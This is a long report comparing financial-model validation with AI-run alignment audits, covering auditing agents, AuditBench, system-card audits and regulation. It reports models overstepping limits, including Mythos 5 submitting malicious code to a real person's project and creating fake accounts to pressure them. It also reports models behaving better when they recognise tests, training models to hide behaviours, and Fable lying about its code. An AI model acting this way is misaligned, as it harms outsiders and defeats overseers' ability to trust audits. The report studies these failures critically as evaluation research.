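The four flawed policies each get four of the six cases right on the simple score, but they find no faults that the fixed workflow had missed. An evaluator who saw only the simple scores might conclude that each policy was a moderately good validator. The decoy flagger gets four cases right despite reporting false defects in both clean scorecards, because the simple score ignores false alarms.

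Ahmadi Achachlouei then added the check for each segment of borrowers to the fixed workflow. The parrot's scores rose to five out of six cases and four out of five faults, although the policy had not changed. The protocol still gives the parrot no credit for detection. It gives the ideal policy a one-time credit for the discovery that led to the new check, so that a useful agent is still recognized after the check is automated in ordinary software.

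Missing answers, including unusable ones, count as misses. For example, if an agent found one of the two faults that the workflow missed, the segment fault, but returned an unusable answer for the other, Q861, its miss rate on those two faults would be 50%. Leaving out the unusable answer would make the rate zero.

### How much a run without failures proves

Suppose a real agent went through 12 cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect run, set that chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

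$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If an agent passes all 12 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/12}$, or about 22%. An agent that fails 22% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing all 12. The evaluator would need at least 299 cases with no failures to bring the bound below 1%, or 473 cases if the agent failed once.

The cases must also be independent. Ahmadi Achachlouei plans a pilot with 12 new families of cases and two versions of each, giving 24 outputs. Treating all 24 as independent would lower the bound to about 12%, but an agent that gets one version wrong may well get the other wrong too. With only the 12 families counted as independent, even a perfect pilot would leave the bound at 22%. The pilot is meant to test whether the method is practical. It fails, for example, if fewer than 20 of the outputs are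 complete or if the two human validators disagree too often about the scores.

### How the test itself went wrong

Earlier versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's test passed all of their own checks (15, 41 and 62 in successive versions) despite containing nine defects that made the results misleading. One defect was that the comparison program never ran the deployed scorecard, so every comparison passed. Another was that the deployed scorecard reused the reference code, so both would have shared any error in that code and the comparison would not have detected it.

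A third defect was wording in the instructions or records that hinted at the answer, so an agent could have found the fault without examining the scorecard. Ahmadi Achachlouei added checks for such wording, but three rephrased hints still passed all 64 checks in the current version. One was a change log that mentioned a "superseded parameter table". The remedy is to have someone independent check the cases for hints.

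AI-assisted reviews found the nine defects. That suggests language models can help find defects in a validation test, but nobody knows how many the reviews missed.

### Language models against fixed checks

A test outside finance comes closest to the comparison that Ahmadi Achachlouei wants. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested CrossAudit, a system that runs fixed checks alongside a language model that reviews the same work. The fixed checks caught all 49 scientific reports whose numbers did not match the files they came from. Another 25 reports contained a wrong result that also appeared in the results file and the log, so nothing was inconsistent. The fixed checks caught none of these, and the language model flagged 23.

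The fixed checks and the language model overlapped more when they examined data. Of 140 faulty items, the fixed checks caught 92, the language model caught 65 and together they caught 112, so 45 of the language model's finds were repeats. The other 20 were among the 48 faults that the fixed checks had missed, or 42% of them. The language model also flagged 2.9% of the clean items. This is evidence that a language model can add something to a fixed workflow, but replacing the fixed checks with it would have let through 47 faults that they caught.

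Dong also had a model review scientific code it had written. Over eight readings, it flagged about 26% of the defective programs and 18% of the correct ones, so a flag was weak evidence of a defect. A model from another company flagged 73% of the defective programs and 36% of the correct ones. The comparison can't show whether the first model had the same blind spots when reviewing as when writing, or was a weaker reviewer in general. Either way, a bank shouldn't assume that a model good enough to write code is also good enough to check it.

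### False alarms in reviews of trading strategies

In finance, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, gave language models simulated trading records to review. A backtest in this sense estimates what a trading strategy would have earned in the past. One common flaw is to let the strategy use prices that a trader could not yet have known. The researchers made 48 flawed backtests and a clean twin for each, and changed the instructions to see what difference they made. These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash when it read computer code:

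| Instructions | Flawed backtests caught | Clean backtests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No list of possible flaws | 35 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| A list of eight types of flaw | 48 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| The list, plus a warning that clean backtests are common | 48 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The perfect result in the last row is less impressive because the model had a list of exactly the types of flaw that the researchers had planted, which a validator in a bank doesn't have. Without the list, the model caught every case in which a strategy used future prices, but only one in six cases of a less familiar error, in which the strategy processes its data using the whole period, including the future.

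The samples are also small. By the formula above, 48 successes with no misses are still consistent with a miss rate as high as about 6%. For any one flaw, with only six examples, the miss rate could be as high as 39%.

Other models did worse with the same instructions and warning. GPT-4o mini caught all 48 flawed backtests but also flagged 38 of the 48 clean ones. In some false alarms, models cited a legitimate safeguard as the flaw, such as a line that set realistic trading costs. DeepSeek made no mistakes when the prompt said it was an auditor, but it missed two flawed backtests and flagged six clean ones when the prompt said it was a risk manager. A bank that changes a few words in the prompt may therefore need to repeat its tests.

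These were small, cheap models that answered each case once, without running code. The results probably understate what the best agents of late 2026 can do, but the task was also much easier than examining a bank's model from beginning to end.

### Language models as judges

Validation also involves judging text, such as whether a report supports its conclusions. *ICBCBench* (2026) found that language models agreed with human experts in 72.9% of comparisons between pairs of financial reports, more often than the experts agreed with each other. Random choices would agree about half the time. Finding an error in a report is a different task. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), the best model was GPT-4o, which is now old. It scored 48% on a measure combining the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct, and 38% on errors of financial reasoning.

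*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), which draws on experience validating generative AI at financial firms, argues that a language model used as a judge should be "a structured evaluator, not a source of truth". Such judges may prefer long or confident answers, or text from their own family of models. Several judges may also agree on a wrong answer because they learned from similar data. The paper recommends using different models, comparing their scores with human-rated examples, and sending strong disagreements to an expert. The last step doesn't help when all the judges make the same mistake.

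Planted errors can reveal such mistakes. *MBABench* (2026) tested a judge of financial spreadsheets by adding a specific error to correct spreadsheets for each thing the judge was supposed to check. The same method can test auditing agents.

### What a supervisor could allow on this evidence

A supervisor could reasonably let a bank use an agent to suggest extra tests and draft findings, as long as the fixed workflow kept running and people still approved the model. If the agent found nothing, the bank would lose time and money but keep its existing checks. The main danger is that staff would check models less carefully because they expected the agent to catch problems. Since the April 2026 guidance excludes agentic AI, the bank would have to set its own limits on how the agent is used.

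A supervisor could not conclude from these experiments that an agent is as good as a human validator, because none of them gave people and agents the same validation work and compared the faults each missed. Ulesov and colleagues prepared 16 cases for human reviewers but did not finish that part of the study. Freddie Mac could at least compare its software's results with underwriters' ratings of the same loans.

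Most banks also don't know how well people check AI. In ProSight's survey, 71% used human review, the most common control on AI, while 10% tested how often a system made things up. Only one bank in five uses tools to formally monitor whether human checks on generative AI work, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. If a supervisor required a person to approve every finding an agent made, most banks would not know how many of the agent's mistakes that person would catch.

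## How well AI systems perform when they run alignment evaluations

AI developers know more than banks do about what their AI checkers miss, because they have trained models to misbehave in particular ways and counted how often an auditing agent noticed. In one large test, an agent with basic tools identified the planted behaviour about 37% of the time, and the best tools raised that above 50%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, nevertheless uses automated audits as part of its case that new models are safe. These audits find real problems, but a clean audit is much weaker evidence than a failed one, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test and an auditor may have the same blind spots as the model it audits.

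### How an auditing agent works

An auditing agent is a language model with a set of tools and another model, the target, to examine. An investigation runs roughly like this:

1. A researcher gives the agent access to the target. The tools may let the agent chat with the target, search its training data or inspect its internal activity.
2. The agent looks for something odd and forms a hypothesis. In an example that Anthropic published in July 2025, the target's internal activity led an agent to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often.
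3. The agent tests the hypothesis, for instance by asking questions to which bottled water would be a strange answer.
4. The agent reports what it found, and a person or another model compares the report with the truth, if anyone knows it.

Other audits begin with a scenario. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, the auditor writes the user's messages and simulates the results of the target's actions. If the target tries to open a website, the auditor generates a fake page, so the target can attempt an attack without harming anyone. The auditor can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach. A separate model, the judge, then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour.

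### Anthropic's three agents

Anthropic built three agents and tested each on models with planted faults.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden goal of a model that keeps it secret | 13% of single investigations succeeded, and 42% when Anthropic pooled many |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that a researcher names | In 88% of runs, the test separated models with the behaviour from models without it |
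| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations and look for anything concerning | Found 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The evaluation agent had the easiest task because it knew what to look for. It failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours, so the 88% average probably overstates how well it would do on misconduct that a model shows only occasionally.

The investigator often fixed on an early idea and stuck with it. Pooling helped, but less than one might expect. If investigations succeed 13% of the time and are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

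$$1-(1-0.13)^n$$

This gives 43% for four investigations and 75% for ten. Anthropic pooled "many" investigations but reached only 42%. The agents may often have made the same mistake, or the system that combined their findings may have failed to pick out the right answer.

The red-teaming agent was tested on only ten behaviours, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, at 95% confidence. It also produced many transcripts that might show a problem, and a person had to review them. In the earlier grid, this agent filters rather than decides. A reader's comment on Anthropic's announcement pointed out that the behaviours it missed included deliberately poor research and cheating on software tests, which are among the more dangerous ones.

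Anthropic acknowledged that it had developed and tested the investigator on the same hidden-goal challenge, which could make the results look better than they would on a new one.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of planted faults. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which made 56 models.

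The researchers also trained the models not to confess. Before this step, models that had learned a behaviour from example conversations admitted it on about 9% of test prompts, and those that had learned it from made-up documents admitted it on about 51%. The stronger of two training methods cut these rates to about 1% and 2%, so an auditor could not rely on just asking the model.

The agent kept a log and a list of suspected behaviours, then submitted up to ten guesses at the end. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

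With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. It easily found behaviours that appear in nearly every conversation, such as flattery, but often missed those that depend on the situation. One target, for example, gave glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent found this only with a tool that made the target write messages users might send. The target wrote some of them as if it were an Anthropic researcher, and when the agent sent these back, the target responded with praise.

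Tools that use a helper model to write many varied prompts worked best, raising the success rate above 50%. Tools that read a model's internal activity gave mixed results overall but sometimes helped a lot. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, one of these tools raised the success rate from 0% to 88%.

The auditing agent did not always perform well when it had good tools. Some tools reliably produced the evidence needed to identify a planted behaviour, but the agent used them only five or ten times, followed false leads, or saw the behaviour without realising that it was the planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". A developer that tested only the tools would overestimate how well the agent could audit, much as Citigroup learned too little by testing its trading systems separately.

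The scoring was also generous, because an agent that reported nine imaginary faults and one real one would count as successful. Because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the success rate doesn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Faults that arise by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than planted ones. In AuditBench, the agent did much better on models that had learned a behaviour from documents than on models that had learned it from conversations. The success rate therefore depends on how researchers plant the fault, and nobody knows which method produces faults most like the accidental ones.

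The targets in AuditBench are also much weaker than the models companies release in late 2026. A stronger target might hide its behaviour better, though a stronger auditor might also be better at finding it.

An auditor's own training can also cause it to miss harmful behaviour. *ANCHOR* (2026) had auditors play malicious users to test whether AI agents would help them. It argues that existing auditors either refuse this role or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, which makes the agents look safer than they are.

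### Automated audits in system cards

Companies usually publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each major release. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company audits each model. People write about 1,150 scenarios, an investigator model runs 2,300 sessions based on them, and a separate judge scores the target on roughly 30 aspects of its behaviour in each session, for a total of about 69,000 scores.

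Anthropic uses these scores to compare its models. In July 2026 it called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". The card for Mythos 5.1 then reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour on the same type of audit.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. It bases this claim not only on the alignment assessment but also on experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and an examination of how the company trained the current models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, relied on that report when it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

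The assessment includes more than the automated audit. One card's alignment chapter also covers reports from staff who tried the model, monitoring of its use inside the company and a review of its training data. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the assessment, which may catch mistakes but is hardly an independent check, since the model being assessed is also a Claude model.

People could read more of the sessions than this arrangement requires. If each of the 2,300 sessions took an hour, one person would need a little over a year to read them all. That is a lot of work when a company releases a model every few weeks, but it is possible, unlike reading every market event. Anthropic's argument for automation was that researchers without AI help might not keep up as the number of models and the scope of each audit grew.

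In July 2026, Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It used an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and identified three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts that should have been included. Staff found the set in August while gathering files for METR, an outside evaluator, and it contained a fourth incident.

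Like the missing data feeds at JPMorgan, this was a coverage failure. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Simpler checks picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Even at five minutes per transcript, about 380 people would need a year to read all 9.2 million.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but proves little. Four successes in four trials are compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%, by the formula in the previous section. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they may have been unusually alike.

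### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has examined in detail a failure that arose naturally. In July 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team discovered the problem after detecting unusual data transfers.

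During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its victims as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model attacked because it believed this. They took the summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's owner was a real person unconnected to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the attack.

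After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But in all 25 runs with 16 additions, it went on with the attack or preparations for it when the researchers let it continue. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An auditor that only interviewed Mythos 5 would have concluded that the model understood the limits and would respect them. The auditor had to give it a long, difficult task and watch what it did to find the fault. The same gap between what a model said and what it did appeared in five other models, though its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the project's owner was real, the gap was clear in three models, all of them Claude models.

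An auditor that trusts the model's explanation of its actions could repeat the model's mistake. Mythos 5 often argued that the owner must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring software would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

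Järviniemi and colleagues then used Petri to test eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the reason it most often gave for not doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
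| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The automated audit reproduced a natural fault and found it in several other models, which is good evidence that such audits are useful once people know what to look for. The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it could not work out how to carry out the attack, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have carried it out.

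AISI used AI-run simulations to test GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, before its public release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reported that the model attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A government body has therefore relied on an AI-run simulation to reach a finding about an unreleased model, although the finding was a warning and not an approval.

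### Evaluation awareness

Opus 5.5's clean record in 300 runs may be due to the model recognising that it was being tested. Newer Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or better at recognising tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

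A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change how it behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate was 57% without the line and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

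Anthropic measures evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scores how far that recognition affected what the model did. According to the card for Mythos 5.2, it shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little idea of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

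The size of the effect determines what an audit score means. Let $a$ be the share of test sessions that a model recognises, $r_t$ its rate of misbehaviour in those sessions and $r_u$ its rate in the rest. The audit measures

$$r_{\text{audit}} = a\,r_t + (1-a)\,r_u$$

Suppose a model misbehaves at peralice's two rates, in 7% of sessions when it suspects a test and 34% when it does not. If it recognised 43% of its tests, the audit would show misbehaviour in 22% of sessions. If a later version recognised 90%, the figure would drop to 10%. Anthropic would seem to have more than halved the problem, although the model would still misbehave in 34% of sessions when it did not suspect a test.

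Evaluators have responded by making their tests more realistic. AISI started its scenarios with a summary of earlier failed attempts, as a model would have in the middle of a long job. If the target noticed a mistake in the simulation, the auditor could go back and correct it, according to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). This worked least well on GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the rest.

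Realism also matters because a model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack more freely than it would in the real world, so the test could exaggerate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such attacks seriously anyway, because Mythos 5 also claimed that real people were imaginary. OpenAI has also found that models reasoned they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

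### Auditors related to their targets

In AISI's study, Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations, classified the results and was one of the eight models tested. If Opus 5 did not recognize some action as harmful, it might take that action when tested and then fail to flag it when classifying the results.

Anthropic has tested for a simpler form of bias, which is whether Claude models score a transcript higher when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their scores by less than 0.2 points out of 10. An older model, Haiku 4.5, showed clearer favouritism.

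This is reassuring about favouritism, but it does not rule out shared failure. The experiment changed only the apparent author. A judge that is too lenient about creating fake accounts, for example, would give the same wrong score whoever the apparent author was, and so would pass this test.

AuditBench's agent ran on Anthropic's software for building Claude agents, while its targets came from Meta's Llama and, in a second set, from the Chinese model Qwen. The published success rates therefore don't show how much worse an auditor might do on a closely related model. An evaluator could measure this by planting the same behaviours in a Claude model and a Llama model and comparing how often Claude missed them in each.

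### One error behind many results

A company could try to make up for weak audits by running many of them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this could produce false confidence even if the AI agents are honestly trying to help. They imagine ten AI-written papers that each give evidence that a new model is safe. The papers look convincing together, but if they all depend on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they provide little more evidence than one paper would.

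The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that each audit misses a dangerous model half the time, and that there is a probability $s$ of a common flaw that blinds all of them. The chance that a dangerous model passes $n$ audits is

$$P = s + (1-s)\,0.5^n$$

If the audits share no flaw, the model passes all ten about once in 1,000 tries. If there is a 10% chance that they share one, it passes about 10% of the time, and a thousand more audits would not bring that below 10%.

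Human researchers also share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more trouble from AI agents:

- Copies of the same model have the same training, so they may make the same errors.
- Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be those that people overlook.
- Agents make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. One might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the target.
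- Agents produce so much research that reviewers may rush.

The paper also argues that trial and error is a poor safeguard, because a developer might discover that an assessment was wrong only after releasing a dangerous model. These are good reasons for concern, but the paper does not measure how much more often AI auditors fail together than people do.

One response is to give agents only work that someone can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, out of small models. The agents could check their scores on several benchmarks to improve their methods, but the researchers kept one more benchmark hidden from them. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the result on the hidden benchmark.

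Testing agents on a held-out benchmark protects against some shared errors, because an agent can't use persuasion to raise its score on a test it hasn't seen. But this works only for faults that people already know how to measure. An audit also has to find faults that nobody has thought of, and no benchmark exists for those.

### Human auditors on the same tasks

Poor results from AI auditors would matter less if people did no better, but there is little direct evidence either way. Anthropic had earlier given its hidden-goal challenge to teams of human researchers. A team that has learned the answer cannot try again, and human auditors differ in skill, so measuring a human success rate would take more experts than anyone could easily recruit. Anthropic can run the same agent from the same starting point hundreds of times to see whether a new tool helps, but its agents sometimes lost track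 during long investigations in ways a person would not.

Chen and colleagues compared AI agents with people at repairing faults, but not at finding them. They asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on repairing seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven because each researcher had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing the results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

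People can also make mistakes when they check an AI judge. While testing Fable 5.2 on a wider set of tasks, peralice reviewed some runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. Fable's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong at first. Closer inspection showed that the grader was right and that Fable had lied about which numbers its code used.

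## Which of the financial conditions AI-run alignment evaluations can meet

No law makes a regulator responsible for approving alignment evaluations, whether people or AI systems run them. FHFA can refuse a credit score and a bank's supervisor can refuse a capital model, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether their evaluations are good enough. The conditions that financial regulators set for automated checks therefore have no legal force for alignment evaluations, but they are a useful list of what a cautious approver would ask for. AI-run evaluations could meet more of these conditions than they do now. The hardest to meet are having real outcomes to check findings about severe misconduct against, and having a miss rate that stays accurate even when the model recognises that it is being tested.

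### Who could accept such an evaluation today

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it must assess their most capable models for serious risks, including loss of human control, and report the results to the European Commission. They normally have to bring in independent evaluators as well.

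California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use outside assessors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses one process for both the Californian and European rules. For the risk that a model might get around human oversight, the process also covers some models that only OpenAI's staff use.

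A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In October, Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice, because the government had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

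Neither the European code nor SB 53 appears to mention evaluations performed by AI, and outsiders can't tell whether the American framework does. A developer could probably report an AI-run audit under the code or SB 53 if it described the method honestly. But this is an inference from an omission, which does not amount to acceptance, just as the American bank guidance did not approve AI validators by leaving out agentic AI.

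In September, six AI companies also signed a White House accord on what the government calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

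For now, the people who most clearly accept or reject an evaluation are the developer's own executives. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has also supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

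Outside evaluators can also accept AI-run checks as evidence for their own conclusions. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it relied partly on an AI review of the model's reasoning to conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures can kill people. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from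 rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that by November the company required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release.

An AI-run audit would be one piece of evidence in a safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its model does not sabotage work, and cites 2,000 audit sessions in which the auditor found no sabotage. The developer also needs evidence that the auditor would have noticed sabotage if it had occurred. That requires a miss rate, the share of actual sabotage that the auditor fails to detect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists treating "absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common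 flaws that outside reviewers find in such arguments.

The developer also writes its own safety case, so someone else still has to challenge it, just as a bank's validators challenge the documents its modellers give them.

### Four levels of outside audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company deserves.

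| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one system from outside, plus some private information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Available now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' workings, safety cases, decision records and staff | Problems in anything they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
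| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Evasion methods that nobody designing the checks knew about | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

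Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading-edge AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The estimates for the top two levels assume that large investments will start soon.

The levels mainly describe how deeply auditors can look and how hard it would be for the company to deceive them. An alignment evaluator also has to worry about a model that misleads both the company and the auditor. At AAL-2, auditors are supposed to investigate whether a model is underperforming on purpose. But no level has a maximum miss rate, so two auditors working at AAL-2 could differ greatly in how many faults they find.

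Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, and suggest that AI could analyse information too sensitive for a company to share directly. People would still lead the audits and take responsibility for them. Losing a certificate is the most automatic part of the scheme, since at AAL-3 a certification would degrade by itself when the company changed something important. Similarly, the bank backtest can end a trading desk's use of a model but can't approve one.

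### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive such access.

METR had already been studying a narrower question at Anthropic, namely how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work is a recent example of how much an outsider can check, though it was not an alignment evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent 11 weeks on it, holding about 15 interviews and examining internal data. METR took no payment but had free use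 of Anthropic's models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Readers can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where redactions mattered.

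The private evidence made a difference to what a reviewer could conclude. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company wrote in the private version of the same document that a speedup of more than two times was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which a reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect.

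*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote this before METR had published any of the work above. The criticism about authority is correct. A bank supervisor can fine a bank or restrict its business, whereas METR can only publish its findings. The criticism about independence is weaker, because METR has published unwelcome findings. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. In the bank supervisors' terms, METR has the expertise for effective challenge but not the standing to force changes, and its independence is disputed.

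### The eight conditions

The following comparison is an inference from the financial cases. No regulator has applied these conditions to AI auditors, and no financial regulator in those cases required all eight for a single check.

| Condition | Example in finance | Can AI-run alignment evaluations meet it? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes | Daily trading losses | Partly for common misconduct; not for severe misconduct | Severe cases are rare, and successful concealment leaves no record |
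| Known error rates | The false-alarm rate of the traffic-light test | Could, for planted faults | Natural faults may be harder to find |
| Comparison with people | Underwriters and software rating the same loans | Could | Few audits have gone to both |
| Proof of coverage | Counting an exchange's messages against those received | Could, for systems and transcripts | Nobody can list every situation a model will meet |
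| Independence | Validators with no stake in approval | Partly | Developers control access, and an auditor may share a model with its target |
| Records others can re-examine | Five-year records of suspicious trades | Does inside the company; could outside it | Developers withhold important evidence |
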